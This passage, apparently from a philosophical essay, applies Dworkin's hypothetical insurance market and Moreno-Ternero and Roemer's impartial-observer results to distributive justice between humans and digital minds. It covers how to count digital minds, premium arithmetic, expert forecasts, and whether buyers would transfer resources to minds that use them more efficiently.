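Moreno-Ternero and Roemer assume that there are facts about who is better off than whom, and that the observer knows them. Even with this knowledge, the observer runs into trouble. They impose two principles. Acceptance, a version of the principle Olga rejects, requires the observer to rank gambles over a particular person's wealth as that person would. Neutrality requires the observer to prefer one position to another exactly when the person in it is better off, so a liking for bodies or hardware plays no part.

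According to Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's Theorem 1, the observer can satisfy both principles only if everyone has the same attitude to risk, measured in welfare. An invented example with three levels of welfare (low, middle and high) shows why. Neutrality requires the observer to value each level equally whether the life is human or digital, so let the low level count as 0 and the high level as 1 for both. Suppose a human would give up a guaranteed middle level for a gamble between high and low only if the chance of high were at least 80 per cent, whereas a digital mind would accept 60 per cent. Acceptance then implies that the middle level is worth 0.8 to the observer as a human and 0.6 as a digital mind, but Neutrality requires these values to be equal. If both minds had the same threshold, the two principles would be compatible and would fix the observer's preferences completely.

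Humans already differ in how they feel about risk, and Moreno-Ternero and Roemer expect their condition to hold rarely, if ever. Adding digital minds could widen the differences. A mind with a thousand copies might care how the copies fare on average, and accept gambles that would frighten someone with only one life. Makers could also choose a mind's attitude to risk. They could even match it to a typical human's, but then the observer's verdict would depend on a product design decision.

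Moreno-Ternero and Roemer offer a way around the theorem. The observer adopts each person's attitude to risk in turn, and converts everyone else's wealth into the amount that would give that person the same level of welfare. This yields one preferred division of wealth per person, and the observer recommends the average of these divisions. The method assumes that enough wealth could raise anyone to anyone else's level of welfare, and Moreno-Ternero and Roemer set aside cases where it could not. Some of the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe would be such cases if they enjoyed pleasures that no amount of money could give a human.

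A related choice is which of a person's preferences the observer should accept. In Karni and Weymark's 1998 version of Harsanyi's theorem, the observer defers to each individual's preferences over whole social outcomes, including any that depend on what other people want. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) contrasts its approach with theirs and counts only preferences over the individual's own outcomes. The difference would matter to a human who resented digital minds getting what they wanted, because Karni and Weymark's observer would have to take that resentment into account.

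### Buyers who keep their ambitions

Dworkin's buyers avoid the theorem because each uses only their own attitude to risk. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer model this with two people, Andrea and Bob. Bob needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off. Behind the veil, a "soul" represents each of them. Andrea's soul knows her attitude to risk, but thinks it equally likely that she will have her own ability to turn wealth into welfare or Bob's. When it considers her having Bob's ability, it counts each unit of wealth as half a unit in Andrea's position.

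A buyer who did not know their substrate would need a similar exchange rate. If a human needed twenty times as much income as a digital mind to live equally well, the buyer could simply divide any human income by twenty. But there is no obvious rate for an experience like holding a child. This problem does not arise in the model because the people in it care only about their own wealth.

The market can survive even if a buyer can infer from her wish to hold a child that she is human, because it relies on supposition rather than sincere doubt. Its designer can stipulate that she has an even chance of being digital. The remaining difficulty is that she must then imagine being a digital mind that longs to nurse a baby. She might be paying to avoid a frustration that hardly any real digital mind would feel.

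Buyers can keep their ambitions but should price only the parts they could pursue in either a human or a digital life, such as finishing a long piece of work or having time with friends. This leaves out some of what people care about most, but it lets buyers compare incomes and run-times, the things payouts can change.

Alternatively, someone else could buy the insurance. Suppose a trustee must choose cover for a client using a file that describes the client's ambitions and attitude to risk, but not whether the client is human or digital. The trustee has no doubts about their own body, so the puzzles about not knowing what one is do not arise. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer think of their souls in much this way, as perfect agents of the people they represent. Such an agent is loyal to one client and need not be impartial, but in their view the rule for allocating wealth must be.

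Real agents are imperfect. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* notes that in many health settings, people are more risk-averse when deciding for others than for themselves. A cautious trustee might buy so much protection against deletion that a client who was never in danger would have little left to live on after paying the premiums. The file also has the same gap as before, because even if it mentions a wish to be held, the trustee still has to judge how bad a digital life would be for someone with that wish, and will probably rely on their own feelings about it.

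### Buyers who know their substrate

Keeping closer to Dworkin's thinner veil would avoid most of these difficulties. Buyers would know whether they were human or digital, and the veil would hide only what they could earn, what living would cost them and how long they would run. A human translator would know her languages and her need for food, but not whether machines had made translation worthless. A digital mind would know how fast it thought, but not whether its operator would keep it running for a week or a century.

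For this to work, the designer has to show buyers the projected spread of incomes without showing which incomes go to humans and which to digital minds. If Dworkin's computer published separate projections for the two groups, every buyer could see which group would do worse, and members of the luckier group would refuse to share a pool with the others. Living costs are harder to hide, since buyers who know whether they eat or run on a chip can make a good guess at which group costs less to support.

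Even with the labels removed, this market could not sell every policy. A digital mind that knows it cannot remember anything for more than an hour cannot insure against that, just as a person born blind cannot insure against blindness. A human could not buy cover against being human either, but could buy it against the low pay or high costs that might come with being human. This may be all the cover that the translator needs. To cover design defects or being human as such, the market still has to keep buyers from knowing whether they are human or digital, and rely on ambitions that make sense in either kind of life.

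### Animals behind the veil

Philosophers have argued over whether a veil can hide what kind of creature one is. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil that hides their class, their talents and even what they value in life. Robert Elliot asked in 1984 how such a theory might apply to animals, and others followed. In *Expanding the Original Position to Animals* (2021), the journalist and animal rights activist Matthew Chalmers argued that the veil should hide species as well.

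Someone behind the veil could turn out to be an animal, because they could reason there and lose that ability when the veil lifts. One objection is that only a human can reason about how to organise a society. Matthew Chalmers answers that Rawls already has people debating before they are born, which is just as impossible.

Another reason Rawls left animals out is that he thought justice was owed to those with two moral powers, the ability to keep to fair terms of cooperation and the ability to form and revise a view of what is worthwhile. Matthew Chalmers points out that newborn babies and people with severe dementia lack these powers, and few would deny that they count. Digital minds that can reason and make decisions might well have both powers, and would then be owed justice under Rawls's test even if animals were not.

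Matthew Chalmers thinks his choosers need to agree only that confinement, pain and slaughter are terrible in order to choose a vegan society, so they need very little in common with a chicken. Insurance buyers need to know far more about what the other life is like, because they have to decide how much of a good life to give up for protection against a bad one. When Chalmers asks readers whether they would like to live in constant darkness, he can reasonably expect their reaction to be some guide to a bird's, but it might be no guide to that of a digital mind that had never had eyes.

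### Whether anyone is unlucky to be human

All the designs that hide the substrate face an objection from the philosopher Susan Hurley, who denied that the case for equality could rest on constitutive luck, or luck in being who one is. Nobody exists before receiving their own make-up, so no one could have been lucky or unlucky to receive it.

According to May, Hurley also argued that even if everything people have is due to luck, and nobody is responsible for it, it does not follow that everyone should have the same. To correct for luck, we would have to know what each person would have had without it, and we cannot work that out from our ordinary judgments about responsibility. For example, it is hard to say what the translator would have earned if luck had played no part in whether she was human.

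Insurance against being human would pay out whether or not the person could have been anything else, like the adopted child's cover against an inherited disease, so the market doesn't need to settle that question. Buyers need two kinds of life with different fortunes and some way to compare them, but they don't need a self that existed first and might have been born into either.

Dworkin's rule that people cannot insure against being who they are applies only to tastes and ambitions, so it does not rule out this reply. A human could therefore insure against needing food, but not against a passion for fine cooking.

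Hurley instead saw the veil as a way to remove bias. People who know that they are human have a reason to favour rules that suit humans, but they would lose that reason if they did not know whether they were human or digital. On this view, the market would be a way to find out what people would think fair if they were unbiased, rather than a way to repair bad luck.

Dworkin's buyers know their attitudes to risk, which May thinks counts against his view. A population of gamblers might buy almost no cover, so the unlucky among them would get almost nothing. Rawls's veil, by contrast, also hides attitudes to risk. The objection is stronger for digital minds, because a company that did not want to pay for longer run-times could build minds that enjoyed taking chances and would turn down the insurance.

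## How the odds, premiums and payouts are set

A buyer who does not know whether they are human or digital has to weigh the probability of being human, the payout and the premium. A simple model from insurance economics connects the three. The figures in the examples are invented, except for the published forecasts of the number of digital minds.

### The fair premium

Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth, W, and has the same probability, p, of turning out to have some condition. A policy pays b to each person who has it. The premium that exactly covers the expected payouts, which economists call actuarially fair, is p × b. In the earlier example of blindness, ten people in a thousand claimed, so everyone had to pay a hundredth of a payout.

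Everyone pays the premium, including those who later claim. The lucky therefore end up with

W − pb

and the unlucky, before they meet any costs of the condition, with

W − pb + b = W + (1 − p)b.

The formula only works if buyers cannot tell who is likely to claim. First Things' *Sovereign Virtue*, which discusses Dworkin's book of that name, explains that otherwise people who expected to earn little would buy a lot of earnings insurance, those who expected to earn a lot would buy little or none, and the premiums would not pay for the benefits. Insurance against being human would fail even faster. If a tenth of potential buyers were human and knew it, only they would buy a policy that paid 40 for a premium of 4, and the insurer would owe each customer ten times the premium.

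### The best amount of cover

To decide how much cover to buy, a buyer compares what resources would do for them in each position. Let u(x) be the well-being a person without the condition gets from x units of resources, and v(x) the well-being of a person with it. The buyer chooses the payout that maximises

p × v(W + (1 − p)b) + (1 − p) × u(W − pb).

Raising the payout by one unit raises the premium by p, which both the lucky and the unlucky pay, so the unlucky gain 1 − p and the lucky lose p. The buyer has a chance p of being unlucky and 1 − p of being lucky, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both p × (1 − p) units. The choice therefore depends on marginal utility, or how much well-being one more unit of resources would add in each position. The buyer should add cover as long as an extra unit would do more good in the unlucky position, and stop when it would do equal good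 in both.

The simplest case is a condition that adds a fixed cost and changes nothing else. Suppose W is 100 and a human body costs 40 more to maintain than a digital mind. Without insurance, a digital mind has 100 to spend on everything else and a human has 60. If p is 0.1, a payout of 20 leaves the digital mind with 98 and the human with 78, so more cover is worth having. A payout of 60 leaves them with 94 and 114, which overcompensates for being human. The best payout is 40, which costs 4 and leaves both with 96.

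If p is 0.9 instead, the best payout is still 40, but the premium rises to 36 and everyone has 64 left. So for a fixed cost, the odds determine the premium but not the payout. This doesn't hold for conditions that lower what a person gains from resources, because equal marginal utility no longer means equal amounts left over.

The odds also affect how much the insurance is worth to a buyer. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, x, so that marginal utility is 1/x. At p = 0.1, this buyer would pay up to 4.98 for full cover with a fair price of 4, so the policy could bear running costs of nearly a quarter of the fair price. At p = 0.9, the buyer would pay at most 36.86 for cover with a fair price of 36, so running costs of 3 per cent would make the policy a bad buy. When nine people in ten have a condition, few lucky people are left to share the cost, and the insurer mostly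 collects money from people and pays it back to them.

Any real scheme costs money to run. According to Bamford's doctoral thesis on Dworkin's insurance scheme, *Egalitarian taxation* (2013), Dworkin expected buyers to accept these costs because they dislike risk. He also thought they would keep the costs down by joining very large schemes, or perhaps a single one, according to Crooked Timber's *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc* (2009).

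### Rare humans and common defects

For blindness, p is the share of people who are blind. For being human, p is the share of all minds that are human, so it depends on how many digital minds there are. The table assumes there are 8 billion humans and that half of all digital minds have a design defect that costs 40 to make up for. Everyone starts with 100 and buys full cover against both conditions.

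| Digital minds | Chance of being human | Premium for being human | Chance of having the defect | Premium for the defect | Left after both premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.89 | 35.6 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 62.2 |
| 72 billion | 0.1 | 4 | 0.45 | 18 | 78 |
| 8 trillion | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 20 | 80 |

Humans become cheaper to cover as they become rarer. With 8 trillion digital minds, a contribution of one unit from everyone would raise about 1,000 units for each human. The same change makes the digital defect more expensive to cover, because almost everyone could then have it.

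These premiums assume that every new mind arrives with 100 units of its own. If the total is instead fixed at 800 billion units, adding digital minds spreads the cost of human bodies more widely but shrinks everyone's share at the same rate. With 72 billion digital minds, an equal share is 10 units and the premium is 4, or 40 per cent of the share. With 8 trillion, the share is about 0.1 and the premium is about 0.04, which is again 40 per cent. The premium becomes a smaller fraction of each share as humans become rarer only if digital minds add to the total wealth, for instance by working.

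### What counts as one mind

Digital minds are harder to count than humans. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider this problem for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. One model can hold a vast number of conversations at once, on machines in many places. If there are minds in such a system, there could be one for the whole model, one for each machine, one for each conversation, or one for each persona, a stable character that the model adopts.

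Suppose a town has 1,000 humans and one model holding 9,000 conversations. If the model is a single mind, the chance of being human is 0.999 and full cover costs 39.96. If each conversation is a mind, the chance is 0.1 and full cover costs 4. The number of minds also determines how many equal shares of wealth there should be, so it affects W as well as p.

Counting machines is the least promising option, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single machine may process many conversations at once. Counting conversations is also difficult, because a service can switch models halfway through one. That conversation would contain two minds if each model's part in it is a separate mind, but only one under the view David Chalmers prefers, in which the same mind continues through the conversation when the model changes.

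Birch rejects all of these options. A language model produces text in small steps, and he thinks that the only links between one step and the next are the transcript and the model's unchanging weights, and that these are too little to make a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between steps. As a model processes each word or part of a word, it stores information that later steps can retrieve. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the step at position 101 has 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this favours treating one model's part in a conversation as the mind, though they consider two views based on personas about as promising. They also accept that no single answer may be clearly correct.

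Buyers in an insurance market need ambitions, which gives some reason to prefer one answer over another about what counts as a single buyer. Beckmann and Butlin report the philosopher Register's view that something without reasonably coherent desires has no coherent interests, and so seemingly cannot be benefited or harmed. A whole model that pursues opposite aims in different conversations would fail this test, but one conversation might pass if it lasted long enough to have aims.

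One reason to count copies of a digital mind as separate buyers is that each has something of its own to insure. If an operator makes a thousand copies, they begin with the same memories and ambitions, but the operator can delete one and keep the rest, or give one well-paid work and another none. However, counting them separately would let an operator create new claims to an equal share of wealth by copying a file.

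### Counting time instead of minds

Counting minds gives one that runs for an hour the same weight as a human who lives for eighty years. An alternative is to count experienced time. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects a virtual friend, a digital companion that a person talks to, to be active for about six hours a week. If there were 72 billion virtual friends, they would be active for a total of 432 billion hours a week. Eight billion humans who are awake for 16 hours a day have 896 billion waking hours a week. Weighted by these hours, the chance of being human would be about 0.67 instead of 0.1, and the premium for cover against a loss of 40 would rise from 4 to 27.

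Faster digital thinking would have the opposite effect. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that a digital mind could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. If the 72 billion companions thought a thousand times faster than humans during their six hours, the chance of being human would fall to about 0.002 and the premium to 0.08.

Short digital lives create another ambiguity. Suppose that 8 billion humans each live for eighty years, while computers always run a billion digital minds, each for a week. At any moment, the chance of being human is 0.89. But about 4.2 trillion digital minds exist over the eighty years, so the chance that a given life is human is about 0.002. Counting experienced time instead of lives gives 0.89 again if the digital minds run at human speed and are active for as many hours a week as humans.

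Counting lives fits Dworkin's theory best, because his envy test compares whole lives and his buyers have a life to plan. A buyer who might turn out to be a single hour of experience would have no plans beyond that hour. But counting lives lets the shortest-lived minds dominate the odds, and their numbers depend on how often operators replace them.

The method of counting digital minds affects premiums more than payouts. Insurance against a fixed cost of 40 pays 40 whether the chance of being human is 0.89 or 0.002, as long as everyone's starting wealth stays the same. A state could therefore decide what it owes each human before deciding how to count digital minds, but it would need the count to set the tax.

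### What the forecasts imply

Shiller forecasts the number of digital minds by estimating demand for products such as virtual friends, robot pets and artificial employees. The median forecast for 2045 is 874 million, and the upper end of the 95 per cent range is 62.6 billion. With 8 billion humans, the chance of being human would be 0.90 at the median and 0.11 at the upper end. The premium against a cost of 40 could therefore be anywhere from about 36 to 4.5 under this one forecast.

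Shiller counts systems that look like minds, based on traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. If one model serves a hundred people as a virtual friend, Shiller aims to count a hundred digital minds. The insurance odds depend on how many digital minds have interests of their own, which could be far fewer, or none.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning systems that have experiences. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, 73 per cent that someone will eventually create one, and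 50 per cent that this will happen by 2050.

Respondents then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimated how long digital minds would take to match various numbers of humans in welfare capacity, meaning how much they could be benefited or harmed. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected far slower growth, so the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years, even without the respondents who answered "never".

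Before the first digital mind, everyone is human and there is nobody to share the loss with, so the premium for cover against a loss of 40 would be 40. If each digital mind had the same welfare capacity as a human, these medians imply that the premium would fall to about 36 five years after the first digital mind and to about 0.3 after ten years.

But the same total welfare capacity can be divided among different numbers of minds. A trillion humans' worth could belong to a billion digital minds, each with a thousand times a human's capacity. The premium would then still be about 36, because each buyer has one equal stake. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years, which makes this case less likely.

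Caviola and Saad gave respondents no rule for deciding what counts as one mind. They could not find a suitable one and thought most answers would not depend on it much, but an insurance premium does. One respondent found it plausible that today's language models already have a large total capacity for welfare, spread across many brief moments of experience, but guessed that the survey was not meant to count that way.

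The medians deserve limited weight. Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations, and professional contacts. They say their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. The forecasts are better evidence that the odds could change very quickly than of what the odds will be in any given year.

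### Whose purchase sets the policy

Dworkin would tax everyone according to what the average buyer would have bought. Bamford points out that this is hard on people with unusual attitudes to risk. Someone who would have gambled on getting rich can object to paying for cover they would have declined, and someone very cautious can object to receiving less cover than they would have bought.

Bamford still defends a single rate, mainly because personal ones would be expensive and easy to manipulate. If the state asked people how much cover they would have chosen, their answers would depend on how their lives had turned out. If it judged this from their behaviour instead, talented people could take extra risks to qualify for lower taxes, while those with poor prospects could act more cautiously to qualify for higher benefits.

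When the price is fair and the condition adds a fixed cost, everyone whose marginal utility falls as they get richer buys full cover, however cautious they are. Their purchases differ once the price also covers the insurer's running costs. Suppose p is 0.1, the cost is 40, and the insurer charges a quarter more than the fair price. A buyer with a marginal utility of 1/x would cut their cover from 40 to about 18, while a more cautious buyer with a marginal utility of 1/x⁴ would cut it only to about 34.

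Suppose the cautious buyers are humans, a tenth of the population, and the rest are digital minds whose makers gave them the less cautious attitude. The average purchase is about 20, so each human receives 14 less than they would have bought. If the makers had built digital minds to enjoy risk and buy nothing, the average would be 3.4. The human cost of 40 would then be almost entirely uninsured, though every human would have chosen to insure most of it. A company could already weaken a digital mind's own claims by making it fond of risk, and if everyone receives the average purchase, it could weaken everyone else's claims too.

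Dworkin answers worries about averaging by arguing that people would choose from a fairly narrow range of policies. The political theorist Robert van der Veen objects that attitudes to risk vary widely. Bamford replies that sensible purchases vary less than attitudes, because very generous cover weakens the incentive to work and encourages fraud, so even extremely cautious people would not insure for complete equality. These drawbacks limit how much cover cautious people would buy, but people who like risk could still buy none.

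Personal rates might be more practical for digital minds than for humans, because an insurer could learn a digital mind's attitude to risk from a record of how it was built. But these rates would also be easier to manipulate. A human who wanted to pass as a gambler would have to take real risks for years, while a digital mind's maker might be able to change the attitudes of a million copies with one update.

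The average could instead leave out attitudes that someone installed. Bamford says that theories like Dworkin's hold people responsible only for authentic choices, and a digital mind could argue that a taste for risk chosen by its maker is not authentic. But humans don't choose their attitudes to risk either; they get them from their genes and upbringing. A narrower rule would leave out an attitude only if whoever installed it stood to gain from lower premiums or payouts. That seems better, because it targets manipulation without excluding every designed mind. But if most makers stood to gain, humans would end up choosing the cover for everyone, and digital minds could reasonably call that unfair.

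### Choosing whole packages

Dworkin generally considers one misfortune at a time, with a separate policy and premium for each. Bamford argues that buyers should choose between whole packages of taxes and benefits, because people buying separate policies might pay twice for the same protection, as when car and household insurance both cover a stolen bag. They might also reject a policy that helps with several problems because no single problem justifies its cost. Free education, for example, reduces the effects of being born poor and helps people make informed choices.

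In a market that covers both humans and digital minds, cheap electricity could lower a human's heating bill and the cost of running a digital mind. Buyers who considered the heating and run-time policies separately might find each too expensive. In a package, the same spending counts towards both.

Bamford has buyers compare types of policy before they settle on amounts, because they can't sensibly decide how much to contribute without knowing what the money will be used for. If they later find that two policies overlap, they can revise the package. Starting with types also makes them consider the costs of running a policy from the start.

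Packages have no obvious average, since there is no midpoint between cheap electricity and a cash grant. Bamford therefore looks first for a package that every buyer would prefer. If there is none, he looks for one that many strongly prefer and few find undesirable. Suppose one group wants package L, another wants package M, and neither can accept the other's choice. A third package, N, that both find acceptable could win even if it is nobody's favourite. If no such compromise exists, the larger group gets its choice.

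This is more realistic than adding up separate premiums, but its results can be less definite. Bamford accepts in a 2015 post on the blog Doug's Tax Appeal, *Interpreting and applying Dworkin's hypothetical insurance*, that the method answers some questions more clearly than others and may require a lot of information about people's values and attitudes to risk.

Behind a veil that hides substrate, buyers would not know whether they were human or digital, so the groups among them would differ only in their ambitions and in how much risk they would accept. Bamford would overrule a minority with an unusual taste for risk if there were no practical way to exempt them. If makers had given most minds that taste, the cautious would be the minority, and the same rule would apply to them instead.

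## Why buyers might send resources to whoever uses them best

If a human body only adds a fixed cost, a buyer insures against all of it, and humans and digital minds end up with the same amount to spend on everything else. The outcome can be very different if being human makes every unit of resources do less good. Suppose a human needs a hundred times the resources of a digital mind to live equally well. A buyer who might turn out to be either could decide that resources would do little good for the human and choose a policy that transfers them from humans to digital minds. This would be a reverse payout, because it would take resources from those in the worse condition.

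### Andrea and Bob

The economist John Roemer has made this objection to Dworkin since *Equality of Talent* (1985). The clearest version uses Andrea and Bob from Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's model, in which Bob needs twice Andrea's wealth to be equally well off. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) suggests that Andrea was born with a better supply of endorphins, so Bob's disadvantage is bad luck and not an expensive taste.

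The souls that represent them behind the veil, each with an even chance of becoming Andrea or Bob, have no money there, so they trade promises. To buy a dollar payable if it becomes Andrea, a soul has to sell a dollar payable if it becomes Bob. Both souls dislike risk and value wealth by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If Andrea's soul would have wealth *a* as Andrea and *b* as Bob, it maximises

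½√a + ½√(b/2).

The formula halves *b*, Bob's amount, to allow for his disadvantage. The two amounts must add up to the total wealth, and Andrea's soul does best when her amount, *a*, is twice *b*. Bob's soul prefers the same split, so after they trade, Andrea has two-thirds of the wealth and Bob has one-third, whatever each had to begin with.

With 90 units to divide, Andrea gets 60 and Bob gets 30. Andrea's soul values this prospect at 5.81, compared with 5.73 for an equal split and 5.48 for a split that would make Andrea and Bob equally well off. The soul dislikes the thought of being Bob, but not enough to give up the larger gains it could make as Andrea. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer point out that a soul may most want to avoid having Andrea's abilities without the resources to use them fully.

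This conflicts with a common view that justice should give priority to the worse off. In the model, priority requires at least that a disabled person get no less wealth than an able one. The impartial observer that John Harsanyi imagined does even worse by this standard, giving Andrea everything if she and Bob are both indifferent to risk.

Roemer (2001), in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, had already argued that an observer of this kind would transfer resources from disabled people to able ones. His later paper with Moreno-Ternero corrects his earlier claim that his principles always determine the observer's preferences. They do so only if everyone has the same attitude to risk, measured in welfare. His examples of such transfers still hold, because the people in them share an attitude to risk.

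### When humans gain a hundredth as much

The gap between humans and digital minds could be much wider than the gap between Andrea and Bob. Suppose, with invented figures, that one buyer in ten will be human, that average wealth is 100, and that a human needs 100 units to get the benefit a digital mind gets from one. This conversion rate, *k*, is then 1/100.

The other number that matters is *g*, which measures how quickly extra resources lose their value as someone gets richer. Economists call it relative risk aversion. In the standard formula, a digital mind with *d* units has a marginal utility of d^(−g). A human with *h* units lives as a digital mind would on *kh*, and each further unit is worth only *k* of a unit to them, so the human's marginal utility is k × (kh)^(−g). The buyer wants these to be equal, which gives

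h/d = k^((1 − g)/g).

| g | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets | What a digital mind would need to live as well as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 111 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 526 | 53 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 778 | 25 | 7.8 |
| Rising without limit | 917 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

At *g* = 0.5, each human gives up about 99 of their 100 units, and each digital mind gains 11. At *g* = 2, each digital mind gives up almost half of what it has, but humans still live only a tenth as well as digital minds, measured by the resources a digital mind would need to live as well as a human does. Humans and digital minds approach equal well-being only as *g* rises without limit.

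Whether extra resources do more good for a human or a digital mind depends on *g*, because being human has two opposite effects. When everyone has 100 units, a human lives only as well as a digital mind with one, so the human needs extra resources more urgently. But the human gets only a hundredth of the benefit that a digital mind living equally well would get from them. If *g* is 2, a digital mind with one unit values extra resources 10,000 times as highly as a digital mind with 100 does. After dividing by 100, the human's next unit does 100 times as much good as a digital mind's. If *g* is 0.5, the poorer digital mind values extra resources only ten times as highly, so the human's next unit does a tenth as much good. If *g* is 1, the two effects cancel out.

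Someone whose *g* is exactly 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve everything they will ever have. Anyone who would refuse the toss has a *g* above 1 and would buy cover that favours humans. Most people would probably refuse, so we should not expect reverse payouts from buyers with ordinary human caution.

Digital minds may give buyers a reason to be less cautious. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could buy extra experience by paying to run faster, with each extra dollar buying about as much experience as the last until the mind neared the limits of the technology. A buyer who valued the thousandth year of experience as much as the first would have a *g* close to zero for this kind of spending, and so would send almost everything to the digital minds.

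### When digital minds feel more

So far, *k* has described what resources can buy. A digital mind might instead feel everything more intensely, so that any improvement in its life counted a hundred times as much as the same improvement in a human's. In that case *k* multiplies the human's whole utility function, and the human's marginal utility is k × h^(−g). Setting this equal to the digital mind's gives

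h/d = k^(1/g).

When *k* is less than 1, this ratio is below 1 for every value of *g*. At *g* = 2, each human now gets 11 units and each digital mind gets 110, compared with 526 and 53 before. More caution narrows the gap but never closes it. A human with 100 units is no longer like a digital mind with one unit, so the human has no special urgency to offset the smaller gain.

Cheap hardware and virtual housing belong inside the utility function because they affect how far resources go, while stronger pleasures belong outside it. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that digital minds could have such pleasures. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, but no single meal can add as many. Evolution therefore favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, an imbalance that engineers need not copy in digital minds.

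But the insurance market cannot reveal a *k* of this second kind. As Shulman and Bostrom note, multiplying someone's utility function by a constant makes no difference to their choices. A digital mind that felt everything a hundred times as strongly as a human could therefore make the same choices as one that did not. Buyers would have to get *k* from a theory of consciousness or well-being, and a company that wanted more resources for its products would have an interest in which theory buyers used.

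### What illness does to the value of money

Economists have looked for a human version of this effect by asking whether money does people less good when they are ill. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) used repeated surveys of older Americans' health, income and subjective well-being. If illness lowers well-being more among the rich than among the poor, money does less good during illness. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a 10 to 25 per cent fall in marginal utility, relative to someone with no chronic disease. For a buyer whose *g* is 1, this would justify leaving a sick person 10 to 25 per cent less than a healthy one for ordinary spending, after medical bills.

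In *Fit to consume*, Leive and Sun (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. They used monthly surveys of about 12,700 people aged 45 to 75 in Singapore, from July 2015 to December 2019. When health worsened by one standard deviation on an index based on seven chronic conditions, spending on non-durable goods fell by 10 per cent, with sharp falls in spending on food, restaurants and holidays. They calculated that marginal utility was 3.5 per cent higher for each standard deviation of better health. People with larger medical savings cut their spending by similar amounts, which suggests that they were not just saving for treatment. In *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance*, Blundell, Borella and colleagues (2024) also found that US households over 65 consume less after a health shock mainly because consumption is worth less to them.

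Other studies point the opposite way. Kools and Knoef, in *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, estimated how much extra income Europeans needed to feel as well off financially after a health shock. They found that marginal utility was about 28 per cent higher for people who had difficulty with daily activities such as washing or dressing. A later version, *Health and Consumption Preferences*, found that it was lower for people with cognitive limitations.

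Income may explain some of the disagreement. De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) found in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence* that worse health lowered marginal utility for older Europeans on low incomes and raised it for those with the highest incomes. One explanation they consider is that rich people can buy costly services at home when they fall ill, while poorer people have fewer ways to adapt.

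The studies closest to Dworkin's question ask people how they would divide money between a future in which they are healthy and one in which they are disabled. According to Leive and Sun, one such survey found that people wanted more to spend if they became disabled. Another found that preferences varied with age and type of disability, and that people sometimes wanted less.

These effects are all far smaller than a hundredfold difference, and the people studied share a biology and are mostly past middle age. But the studies make it doubtful that a worse condition always raises or always lowers the value of money. De Donder and colleagues note that illness can make home alterations and care more valuable and travel less so. Similarly, a human in an expensive world might urgently need money for rent but have much less use for any money beyond that.

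### Insuring powers instead of welfare

When someone put the Andrea and Bob example to Dworkin at a conference in Halifax in 1985, he answered that he would not use the insurance device where it gave such a "pathological" result. Roemer and Trannoy, who report the exchange, think this is probably unworkable because nobody can list the pathological cases in advance. Dworkin's reply also weakens the theory, because if we discard the market's results whenever they seem unfair, we are relying on a view of fairness we already had.

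Dworkin's better reply is that his theory is about resources, and his buyers insure their powers, not their welfare. A blind person has a claim because they lack sight, whether or not they are unhappy. A buyer whose ambition is to write a history of Portugal may not care that a digital mind would enjoy writing it more.

This reply deals with digital minds' stronger pleasures, except for buyers whose main ambition is pleasure. It is less effective against digital minds' lower cost of living. Suppose the history takes 100 units to write as a human and one unit as a digital mind. With one human for every nine digital minds, ensuring that everyone could finish would cost an average of 10.9 units per person. If average wealth is 100, the buyer can afford this and will give humans a hundred times as much as digital minds. If average wealth is only 5, the buyer will fund the digital minds first,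 because 0.9 units per person secures a 90 per cent chance of finishing the history. That leaves 41 units per human, which is not enough to finish it. So the reply works well when wealth is plentiful and ambitions are limited, but fails when resources are scarce.

Roemer would deny that we can separate powers from welfare in this way. He argues in *Equality of Talent* that the only coherent conception of equal resources implies equal welfare. Roemer and Trannoy add that a soul cannot choose insurance without comparing how well off it would be as different people. They are right that buyers need some way to compare lives, but it need not be welfare, since the historian can compare a human life with a digital one by the chance of finishing the book in each.

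### Aversion to disaster

Buyers might also refuse reverse payouts for fear of ending up with almost nothing. John Rawls relied on this kind of fear when he argued that people behind his veil of ignorance would protect the worst off. He thought they would care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and that the alternatives could have outcomes they would find hard to accept. Roemer and Trannoy object that rationality does not require such extreme caution. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer add that real people often risk their lives, so they cannot be that cautious.

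But a buyer can fear one disaster without fearing every risk. Suppose a human needs 40 units to stay alive and gets a hundredth of a digital mind's benefit from anything beyond that. A buyer with a *g* of 0.5 who thought death no worse than having nothing to spend would let the humans die and give each digital mind 111 units. If the buyer instead thought death was worse than having nothing to spend, by at least a fifth of the well-being a digital mind gets from 100 units, the buyer would keep the humans alive, giving each human about 41 units and each digital mind about 107.

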